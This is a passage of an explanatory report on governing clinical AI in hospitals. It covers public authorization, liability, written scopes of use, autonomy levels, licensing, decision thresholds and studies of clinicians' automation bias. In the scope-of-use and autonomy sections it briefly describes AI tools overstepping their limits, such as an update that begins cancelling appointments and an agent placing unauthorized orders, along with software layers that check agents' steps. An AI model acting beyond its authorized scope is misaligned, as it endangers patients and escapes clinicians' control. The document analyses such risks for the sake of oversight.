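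Yu acknowledges that these rights have limits. Explaining the software to a patient with a suspected stroke could delay treatment. Unconscious patients and young children can't exercise the rights themselves, and a teenager may welcome AI that a parent rejects. People with poor digital skills may formally have the same rights but little ability to use them. The right to refuse AI is also meaningless without a reasonable alternative, and few patients have a real choice if they must wait four months longer for care without it.

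EU law already gives patients some protection. Data protection rules restrict fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A hospital may be able to avoid the restriction by having a doctor make the final decision, but the EU's highest court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. Once the AI Act's high-risk list takes effect, patients sorted by an emergency triage system will also be able to ask for an explanation of its role. That right covers only uses on the list, so the Act would not give it to a patient whose head scan was analysed by an AI medical device.

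Liu and Liu distinguish between voice (influence over a system's purpose and rules), contestability (the ability to get a decision reconsidered) and exit (a practical way to avoid the system). Having one does not guarantee the others. For example, a patient can ask the doctor to turn off the microphone used for note-writing, but an AI system may still set their place in the queue.

Patients know better than anyone how pain, delay or a false alarm affects them, but their interests conflict, since moving one person up a queue moves someone else down. Public opinion also depends on what people are asked. In a 2023 survey that Liu and Liu cite, 62.7% of US adults rated it "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important. Two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met over five days, preferred accurate AI to explainable AI in the healthcare examples they considered.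 This suggests that members of the public can deal with difficult trade-offs when they have time and information. Hospitals seldom provide these, and they usually treat the public's views as advisory.

### Approval is not authorization

Liu and Liu, of West China Hospital and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, argue that a hospital can obtain every approval described above and still have no right to use an AI system the way it does. They define "institutional approval" as the regulatory, professional and organisational permissions that let a hospital deploy AI. "Public authorization" depends on whether the hospital can justify its use of power to the people affected, including those who disagree, and on whether those people can influence, contest and revise that use.

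One of their examples is referral triage software, which sets the order in which a specialist sees referred patients. It may never diagnose anyone, but it changes who gets care and when. Evidence that it classifies patients accurately does not justify the definition of "urgent" that someone chose for it. They also cite care.data, an English programme for sharing patient records, which claimed a public benefit but fell short on public engagement, transparency and safeguards. They add that the case does not show that their own framework would have worked.

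The gap they describe is that nobody takes responsibility for choosing the threshold. More approvals do not close it, because each one covers something different. The FDA assesses the manufacturer's claims, the committee approves the purchase, and the board licenses the radiologist, but none of them has to justify the threshold.

Their remedy has three parts. Affected people must have real influence over the decision, the purpose and the distribution of benefits and burdens must be defensible, and the hospital must keep answering for the system as conditions change. To make this checkable, they propose three minimum auditable conditions:

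- **Visibility.** The people whom a deployment affects can find out about it.
- **Affected-party input.** Those people have a structured say before the hospital fixes the system's purpose and conditions of use.
- **Conditional reviewability.** The hospital defines in advance at least one trigger for a formal review, and a named person or body outside the team running the system can invoke it.

A hospital might meet the last condition by letting its patient council demand a review whenever an audit finds that the head-scan tool misses twice as many bleeds in one age group as in another. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because an outsider can check whether the trigger for a review exists, and the team that bought the tool can't quietly ignore it.

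The conditions concern procedure. A separate public authorization test has five questions about the deployment itself, which the hospital should answer before launch, at set intervals and after any material change:

1. Does the system serve a purpose that the hospital can defend in public? Good benchmark scores or savings are not enough without a meaningful benefit over a suitable alternative.
2. Who benefits, and who bears the burdens? The hospital needs results for separate groups of patients, and must also count the extra work for staff and carers.
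3. Does the system create, reduce or reproduce exclusion, for instance of people who speak another language, have a disability or lack internet access?
4. Do affected people have a meaningful choice and a way to contest decisions? If they can't avoid the system, the hospital must say so and explain its safeguards.
5. Does the authorization remain justified over time? There must be reviews, records of complaints, and criteria for restricting or withdrawing the system.

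A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. If the head-scan tool is excellent on average but misses bleeds in older patients, a popular public consultation does not fix that. The hospital still has to justify the use further, change it or review it.

Liu and Liu would give the public more power when the stakes are higher. For low-impact tools that patients can easily avoid, participants could just advise. For more consequential uses, they should help set the conditions and decide what triggers a review. For high-impact or unavoidable uses, they might be given power to pause the system. Individual patients could not veto a shared service, nor could a majority vote away safety duties or protection against discrimination.

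Liu and Liu acknowledge that their proposal is untested. It also leaves the hospital with a lot of control, because the hospital draws up the list of affected people and a body within it settles disagreements. Liu and Liu would require the hospital to publish its reasons, record dissent and allow an appeal to a body outside the deploying team. If that outside body can only object in writing, the hospital could meet every requirement and still do what it had planned.

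### Cost, delay and the small clinic

These requirements take time and money, and delay can hurt patients. If a tool would catch two bleeds a month that radiologists miss, a six-month consultation would delay diagnosis for twelve patients. Liu and Liu accept that their requirements may delay beneficial systems, tire out participants, duplicate existing oversight and favour large hospitals and established vendors.

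They propose that small organisations keep the same functions but simplify the procedures. A community clinic could consult its existing patient advisory group, interview a sample of patients, and ask a few clinicians to review the plan. It could record the decision on a standard template, publish it on an existing web page, and name its current safety lead to receive concerns. Regional networks could share technical assessments, contract templates and an independent route for appeals. The clinic would still have to judge the effects on its own patients, but low-impact tools that are optional and easy to reverse would get only a brief review.

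This is a good answer for a clinic choosing one important tool. It is less convincing for a four-doctor practice whose record supplier adds five AI features in a year. Someone there has to read the documentation, and the practice has little power to change the supplier's terms. Liu and Liu suggest pooled purchasing, and say that a hospital or clinic that can't secure essential review rights should restrict or decline the use. Declining may be unrealistic when the feature is part of the record system the whole practice depends on.

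Liu and Liu recommend conditional authorization, in which approval covers a stated purpose, population and degree of autonomy and comes up for review at a set time. Under this approach, a large hospital could reduce delay by consulting patients quickly about a narrow use, then consulting more widely before expanding it. Whether the benefits justify the staff time is an open question, and Liu and Liu call for studies that measure both.

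### Who pays for the harm

A US patient harmed by care that involved AI might sue the doctor for failing to act with reasonable care, the hospital for its own or its employees' negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product. The contract between the vendor and the hospital can then change who pays. Under an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital may have to pay for a fault that only the vendor could have fixed.

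In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says it builds on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI. The framework is a policy statement and does not bind courts or vendors. As a doctors' organisation, the association also has an interest in reducing its members' share of the blame. Its criticism of indemnification is still reasonable, because a vendor that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

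In *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises for HIFA, a global health information network, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the human in the loop is more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection, for three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A single, supposedly neutral reviewer can't see harms that fall on people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. In many poorer countries, where one clinician may have an enormous number of patients, a rule that assumes a human is always available could even increase the risk.

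Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI output as one input among several in their decisions, that communities own governance bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The community bodies would have more power than the advisory groups that Liu and Liu accept for low-impact tools, but they could also use it to suspend systems that benefit patients.

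There is a case for institutional liability even if human review is more than symbolic. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If an AI tool's threshold for flagging scans is too high for a hospital's patients, a committee can fix it in an afternoon, whereas forty radiologists can only compensate by searching every scan harder. If a vendor's update makes the tool worse at every hospital, the vendor can fix it most cheaply. A radiologist who sees an obvious bleed and ignores it should still be liable, because nobody else could have prevented that mistake so easily.

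Under new EU product liability rules, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A person injured by defective software put on the market after that date can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules do not cover a hospital that used a sound tool on the wrong patients. Fines under the AI Act punish the organisation but do not compensate the patient.

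### How jurors judge the doctor

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how ordinary people assign blame when a doctor uses AI. They asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. Each participant read one of four versions of the case, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

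Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) looked at missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI tool had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the tool had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not reliably different from the result without AI. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the tool was wrong.

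The percentages are a poor forecast of trials because these were written cases with no opposing lawyers, judge's instructions or discussion among jurors, and because most real malpractice claims never reach a verdict. The direction of the results still matters, because a doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to go along with a flag even when it looks wrong. Participants judged the doctor, so the results are little evidence of how jurors would judge a committee that chose the threshold.

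### Do the people who decide also answer?

The people who decide how an AI tool is used often do not answer for the harm it causes. Suppose a vendor set the default threshold for a head-scan tool three years ago, the hospital committee approved the purchase without discussing the threshold, and a radiologist then missed a bleed that the tool had not flagged. The radiologist had no say over the threshold but is the easiest person for the patient to identify and sue. The vendor can blame the committee, and the committee can blame the radiologist.

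Patients who wait longer because of an AI-ordered queue may have nobody to sue, since the delay may be lawful and every clinician may have acted carefully. These patients need someone who can explain the order of the queue and change it if the explanation is bad, so public authorization matters even where liability rules work well.

The person who makes a decision does not always have to pay for the harm it causes. Legislators answer to voters, regulators answer to legislators and courts, and a doctor's insurer usually pays the damages. These arrangements are acceptable as long as each important choice belongs to someone who must give reasons for it and stands to lose something if the reasons are poor. A hospital can arrange this for the head-scan threshold without a new law. It can name the person who chose the setting, record their reasons, and refuse a contract that makes the hospital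 pay for faults only the vendor can correct.

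## Writing down what a system may and may not do

Naming a person to answer for an AI tool achieves little unless the hospital also writes down what the tool may and may not be used for. The document might be two pages long, and it is clear enough if a night-shift nurse can use it to tell whether the tool may handle her patient.

Suppose a hospital wants AI to clear normal chest X-rays, which means that the tool reports a film as normal and no radiologist looks at it. An invented scope of use could have these ten entries:

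| Item | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify chest X-rays with no abnormality | Staff ask the tool other things, such as whether a feeding tube is in the right place, that nobody has tested |
| Action | Send a "normal" report to the referring doctor, and nothing else | After an update, the tool also starts to cancel follow-up appointments |
| Patient group | Adults whom family doctors refer | A model that learned from adults assesses a child |
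| Setting | The outpatient X-ray rooms at the main site | Intensive care staff use it on films from a portable machine, where the images are worse and the patients sicker |
| Required inputs | Front and side views, age, reason for referral | The tool gives a confident answer from half the information |
| Exclusions | Known cancer, chest surgery in the past year | Each doctor decides privately whom to leave out |
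| Autonomy level | Clears films alone below the threshold and only advises on the rest | The referring doctor can't tell whether a person has seen the film |
| Escalation rules | All other films go to the duty radiologist, who reads them within four hours | Films collect in a folder that nobody opens |
| Named owner | The head of chest radiology | Nobody has to justify the threshold or switch the tool off |
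| Expiry date | In twelve months, or at the next software version if that comes sooner | The permission outlasts the evidence for it |

Drug regulators use a related idea, "context of use", for AI that helps develop medicines. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a list of permitted drugs defines part of what the system may do. Public authorization requires that affected patients have a say before the entries become final.

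Hospitals probably neglect the required inputs most, because a language model will usually produce something whatever it receives. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, imagine a tool that summarises a breathless patient's history fluently but omits a recent medication change. In another scenario, a draft chemotherapy dose looks plausible but may not reflect the patient's latest dose adjustments or blood test trends. A rule that the tool may not suggest a dose without a kidney test from the past two days would prevent some of these errors, and ordinary software can enforce it.

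An escalation rule has to specify what triggers it, who receives the case, how soon that person must respond and what happens if nobody does. In a third scenario from Pan and colleagues, a tool drafts replies to patients' messages, and some drafts are too reassuring and miss signs that the patient needs urgent attention. A rule that sends every message mentioning chest pain to a nurse within ten minutes might help. An instruction to "escalate where appropriate" would not, because the tool has failed to detect that escalation is appropriate.

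Utah may soon require some of this by law. In November 2026 a state office published draft language for the 2027 legislative session that would require hospitals to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a newsletter article, lists them: which version is running, how autonomous it is, which patients it is for, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it, who hears about failures, and who deals with legal claims. The software version is a good addition because a scope of use written for version 3 may not apply to version 4. The six questions do not cover when the permission ends.

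An expiry date means that whoever wants to keep the tool has to bring evidence that it still works. Otherwise, a radiologist who distrusts it has to persuade the hospital to stop using it. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) takes a similar view, in which a hospital grants an AI system autonomy within limits and can take it away again. It proposes a separate layer of software that checks whether each of an AI agent's planned steps is allowed and calls in a clinician when the rules require one. Hospitals that use agents will need something like this, because a written policy alone does not stop an agent from placing an unauthorized order.

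A list of permitted tasks works badly for a general-purpose chatbot, because clinicians might ask it about anything. The hospital can still restrict what staff enter and what the chatbot can do. It might let staff ask any medical question, forbid them to paste in patients' names, and give the chatbot no access to the ordering system. These rules leave more to the clinician's judgment than the X-ray tool's scope does, but a wrong answer can't become a wrong prescription unless a person acts on it.

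### Five levels of autonomy

"Under human oversight" can describe almost any arrangement, so the entry for autonomy level needs more exact words. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale with five levels. Insulin for a patient on a ward makes a convenient illustration:

| Level | What the system does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | Charts the week's blood sugar readings |
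| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends a decision | Suggests two more units of insulin |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that takes effect once a person authorises it | Fills in the order, which goes to the pharmacy when the doctor approves it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts alone within fixed limits | Changes the dose by up to two units a day and calls a doctor about anything larger |
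| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts how it does so | Runs the patient's diabetes treatment for months and revises the plan as it goes |

The level applies to one task and one action in a given workflow, so a single product can have several levels. It depends only on whether the system has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far into the future the system acts and whether it can change its own scope, but these describe the arrangement without affecting its level.

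Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the suggested dose still has to write the order, which gives her a moment to think. At A2, the system has already prepared the order and she only has to click once. Liu and Liu therefore require her authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

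The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts within limits that people authorised in advance, without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Utah's draft draws its main line in much the same place. "Assistive" tools take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, while tools that act without prior review may operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

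The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical change from advice to delegated execution at its Level 3, which happens to match. But "Tier 0" in the scheme of Pan and colleagues covers tasks that a physician must lead, such as setting a chemotherapy dose, while A0 covers the most harmless things a system can do. A hospital should therefore write the level out in words.

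### Placing three systems

Software that reads a doctor's notes and fills in orders for blood tests is at A2 if the doctor approves each order, and at A3 if it places the orders itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same distinction, and adds that human oversight is most useful before a serious or irreversible action and much less useful as a nominal last check.

A doctor who clicks "approve all" on thirty orders has hardly made an informed decision about each patient, so the software is at A3 in practice, whatever the paperwork says. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft would not count a review as meaningful if the clinician checks only a sample of outputs, checks them after they have reached the patient, has to step in to stop them from going ahead, or has too many to judge.

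Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, analyse a system that sorts prostate MRI scans into three groups. When it is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists read the less certain negatives and the likely cancers. The system would therefore be at two levels, A3 for the confident negatives and A1 for all other scans. Shojaei and colleagues cite an estimate that filtering out straightforward scans could cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

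The head-scan tool that moves suspected bleeds up the radiologists' list is harder to classify. A radiologist reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, which suggests A1. But nobody authorises the reordering, and whenever one scan moves up, others wait longer. If the tool misses a patient's bleed, that patient's scan might slip from fourth place to ninth.

A3 seems the better label for reordering the list, because the reordering takes effect without a decision about the case and the delay can injure someone. One could object that reordering is office work, not a clinical action, and that a coordinator can always undo it. The label matters in practice because a hospital that files the tool under "advice" will probably never measure how long the unflagged patients wait. Liu and Liu acknowledge that independent researchers still have to test whether different people would classify the same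 system alike, and people might well disagree about this one.

### The evidence for a level

Liu and Liu record the permissions in an "automation scope of practice", named after the scope of practice that defines what a nurse or doctor may do. The automation scope lists what the system may do and under what operating conditions, much like the ten entries above. In an earlier version, Pan and colleagues first divide the work into tasks and give each one a provisional tier. They then ask how bad and how reversible an error would be, how uncertain the output is, and whether bias could affect the decision. After that, they decide who may act on the output and who must check it. A task moves to a stricter tier when, for example, the patient is unstable or the data are incomplete.

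The second document is an "autonomy safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, long used in industries such as nuclear power, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Liu and Liu's version must link the system's authority to evidence from the actual deployment and state the remaining risks. For the X-ray tool, the claim might be that no more than one in 500 cleared films is abnormal. The evidence might be 10,000 of the hospital's own films that radiologists also read, and a remaining risk might be that few of those patients had ever had tuberculosis. If later results exceed the limit, the tool drops to A1 and radiologists read every film again. Liu and Liu want such downgrades planned in advance, and they say A1 or A2 may remain the right level permanently.

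In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a companion paper about robots and other AI that acts physically, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that competence is necessary but that permission should also depend on how recoverable a failure would be. They ask whether people can detect the failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat the harm, and contain the consequences. If a robot that turns patients in bed does not meet these criteria, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse to authorise it.

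The same criteria are useful for software. A wrongly booked appointment scores well on all of them. A cancer that the tool missed on a film scores badly on the first, because nobody has a reason to look at the film again until the patient gets worse. The hospital therefore has to look for such misses, even if the tool is more accurate than its radiologists.

Irreversible harm does not always call for a lower autonomy level, though. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory specialists, gives the example of an eye surgery robot. The surgeon may not see enough or react fast enough to correct the robot, so intervening during the movement could make the operation more dangerous. The chapter recommends continuous oversight and periodic review of results instead. Liu and Liu's principle that human control belongs where it can change the outcome supports a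 similar conclusion.

### Trainees and licences

Other writers would treat AI more like a person joining the profession. Medical students first observe, then work under direct supervision, then under looser supervision, and finally alone. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for extending trust to AI tools just as gradually, and notes that a student may be ready to take a history in one situation but need close supervision in another. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, describe an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk, routine work, with sources attached, for a clinician to review. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) holds that nobody should grant AI autonomy before the evidence supports it, and that even convincing evidence justifies only limited direct action under continued supervision.

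This is sensible advice about the order in which to do things, but comparing software to a trainee is misleading about what a good record proves. A junior doctor who has managed 200 patients well has shown a general competence that will probably carry over to a slightly different patient. A model with the same record may fail on that patient in a way no doctor would. A vendor can also replace the model overnight, whereas the junior doctor remains the same person. And because trainees are supposed to become independent, a hospital that thinks of its software as a trainee may give it more independence simply because time has passed.

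Licensing would move part of the decision out of the hospital. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues. An AI system would pass technical tests and go through a supervised "residency" at accredited centres, then receive a licence that defines its functions, patients and degree of autonomy. Testers would rerun the benchmarks every year, and a board could put the system on probation or revoke its licence. Developers would carry more of the liability as the system's autonomy increased.

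Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan for licensing AI in April 2026. Emanuel was also one of the four who argued that AI alone is likely to outdo doctors who use it. In an interview in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Bergman says that an AI for primary care would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would last one or two years and might, for instance, let the AI take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone.

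A licensing board could run a common test, collect complaints from the whole country and publish the names of models it has disciplined, which few hospitals can do. This would help a four-doctor practice a great deal. But passing a test is weak evidence that a model will work well in a particular clinic. Bergman himself says that hospitals must test tools on their own patients, and cites Epic's sepsis model as a case where good reports from the vendor did not guarantee good performance. Bressman and colleagues would have each hospital's committee set "local privileges" within the licence. Those privileges amount to a scope of use, so the licence would set the outer limit and the hospital would still have to write its own scope of use.

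How hard the licence is to get also matters. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has written a model bill that would give AI companies a two-year provisional licence to provide care. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a state would have 90 days to decide on an application, and if it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive the licence based on its own sworn statement. An AI system could then be licensed across an entire state without anyone taking responsibility for the decision. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

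### What a threshold implies about missed disease

The chest X-ray tool gives each film a probability, *p*, that it shows an abnormality. Let *M* be the cost of missing an abnormality and *R* the cost of having a radiologist read one film, including whatever other work has to wait. If the tool clears the film, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If the radiologist reads it, and would catch the disease, the cost is *R*. So the tool should clear the film alone when

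*p* × *M* < *R*, or equivalently *p* < *R* / *M*.

If missing an abnormality is 500 times as bad as having a person read a film, the tool may clear films whose probability of showing an abnormality is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. The right threshold depends partly on the abnormality, since overlooking a collapsed lung is much worse than overlooking an old scar.

A hospital is more likely to choose between settings than to write down *M*. In an invented batch of 10,000 chest X-rays, 500 are abnormal and 9,500 are normal. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the tool holds back for a radiologist.

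| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98% | 99.5% |
| Abnormal films the tool clears by mistake | 10 | 2.5 on average |
| Normal films the tool clears | 5,700 | 3,325 |
| Normal films left for radiologists | 3,800 | 6,175 |

Setting B avoids 7.5 more misses than setting A, but radiologists read 2,375 more normal films, or about 317 for each miss avoided. At a minute per film, the extra reading takes roughly 40 hours, or more than five hours per miss avoided. A hospital should prefer B if it considers a miss worse than 317 extra readings, and A otherwise. Hospitals could disagree about this while accepting every figure in the table.

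Radiologists would need 95 hours to read the 5,700 normal films that setting A clears, and other patients' CT scans would wait in the meantime. Some people will find it repugnant to weigh a missed cancer against such delays, but having radiologists read everything would cause the delays even if the hospital refused to discuss the trade-off.

The formula's results depend on its assumptions. If radiologists would catch only 80% of the abnormalities that setting A misses, B avoids six misses instead of 7.5, with about 396 readings for each miss avoided. That catch rate is plausible because those films are likely to be the difficult ones. The probabilities must also be accurate, so that about two in every 1,000 films rated at 0.2% are abnormal.

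These figures may stop being accurate when the patients change. If the hospital moves the tool to an emergency department where 2,000 of 10,000 films are abnormal, and the tool performs exactly as before, setting A will miss 40 abnormal films and clear 4,800 normal ones. One cleared film in 121 will then be abnormal, compared with one in 571 among the outpatients. A threshold that works well in one setting can therefore work badly in another, so the scope of use has to specify both patients and setting.

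An overall sensitivity figure can also hide differences between groups of patients. Setting A's 98% could be an average of 99% for 400 younger patients with abnormal films and 94% for 100 older ones. The older patients would then account for a fifth of the cases but six of the ten misses. A lower threshold for them would narrow the gap but require more readings.

### Systems that learn when to defer

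A fixed threshold doesn't account for which films radiologists find difficult. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) sets out a method called "learning to defer", in which the system's decisions depend on the person's abilities as well as its own. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have the image, the correct diagnosis and the human reader's diagnosis. It learns to hand over the cases where a person is likely to outperform it by enough to justify the extra time.

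Suppose an error is as bad as 100 readings by a radiologist. On one film, the tool has a 6% chance of being wrong and the radiologist has a 2% chance. Keeping the film has an expected loss of six readings, while deferring has an expected loss of three, two for the possible error and one for the reading, so the tool defers. On another film, the tool's chance of error is still 6%, but the radiologist's is 9%. Deferring would now have an expected loss of ten, so the tool keeps the film. A system that used only its own confidence would have treated both films the same way.

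Hospitals can also write the rule for delegating cases by hand. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and support clinicians on the rest. Written criteria will sometimes misassign a case that a learned rule would assign correctly, but a committee can read the criteria and object to them.

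People still have to make many decisions even when the system learns the rule. People chose the figure of 100 readings per error and decided to treat a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone also has to choose whose diagnosis counts as correct in the training data and which radiologists to compare the system with, since a specialist may have read the old films while a trainee is on duty tonight. The hospital has to limit how many films the system may defer in an hour, name who receives them, and list the patients who go to a person regardless of what the system calculates.

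The learned rule can also preserve bad working conditions. If radiologists made many mistakes at night because one of them was covering three hospitals, the system will learn to read the night films itself. That may well be safer for tonight's patients, but the hospital might do better to hire a second radiologist, which the system has no way to propose. Its estimates of radiologists' accuracy also go out of date, because once it reads all the easy films, it gets no new evidence of how well people read them. The hospital therefore has to keep sending radiologists a random sample of those films.

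## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Requiring a clinician to check each AI output assumes that the clinician will notice most errors. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in AI advice, and the results have usually been discouraging. Results have been better in trials with real patients and working tools, partly because those tools seldom give wrong advice.

### A heart-sound tool that stops working

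In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told them the system was 96% accurate, but had scripted its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

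The participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves, but it did not help. In the last block this group scored 52.08%, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the advice first. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the bad advice was leading them to change correct ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues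 tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and nearly half reported no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. They also worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with an image from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong. It is therefore uncertain how much of the final drop came from the advice and how much from the mismatch. Participants who answered before seeing the advice heard the same mismatched recordings, and their first answers stayed steady, which suggests that the advice caused the drop. But that comparison included only 24 people.

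### Wrong advice and missing flags

Earlier work on mammograms had shown that wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The experiment doesn't show how often experts are misled in a clinic, because real products are wrong much less often and no patient's care depended on the answers.

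People may be just as bad at resisting wrong advice from other people as from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice was about equally harmful whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Language models can mislead doctors too, even doctors trained in using AI. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* first described a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group was given ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The other was given answers in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the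 cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, put the loss of accuracy from the wrong advice at 14 to 18 percentage points. The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent this loss, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

Many clinical chatbots now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its citations and decide whether to change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where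 they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. Checking sources protects physicians from a wrong answer much less when its citations look relevant than when they are irrelevant.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI has not necessarily deferred to it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 Spanish family doctors. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. But doctors who could not see it also gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like automation bias here may just be two parties finding the same case hard. (The AI's maker employs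 one of the authors.)

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors. Still, it suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is there.

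When an AI tool is accurate, reviewers have few errors to adopt. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of AI on lung tissue samples, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists improved with the AI more often than they got worse. They got worse in 32 readings and clearly adopted the AI's error in 12.

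### Drafts that look finished

Generative tools produce fluent notes and messages that a clinician only has to sign. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which primary care doctors often sent AI-drafted replies to patients without correcting the errors in them. Van Zyl cites reviews of AI scribes that found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person and subtle inventions in the notes. None of the products in those reviews was consistently free of errors. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that working with language models improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but that factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%.

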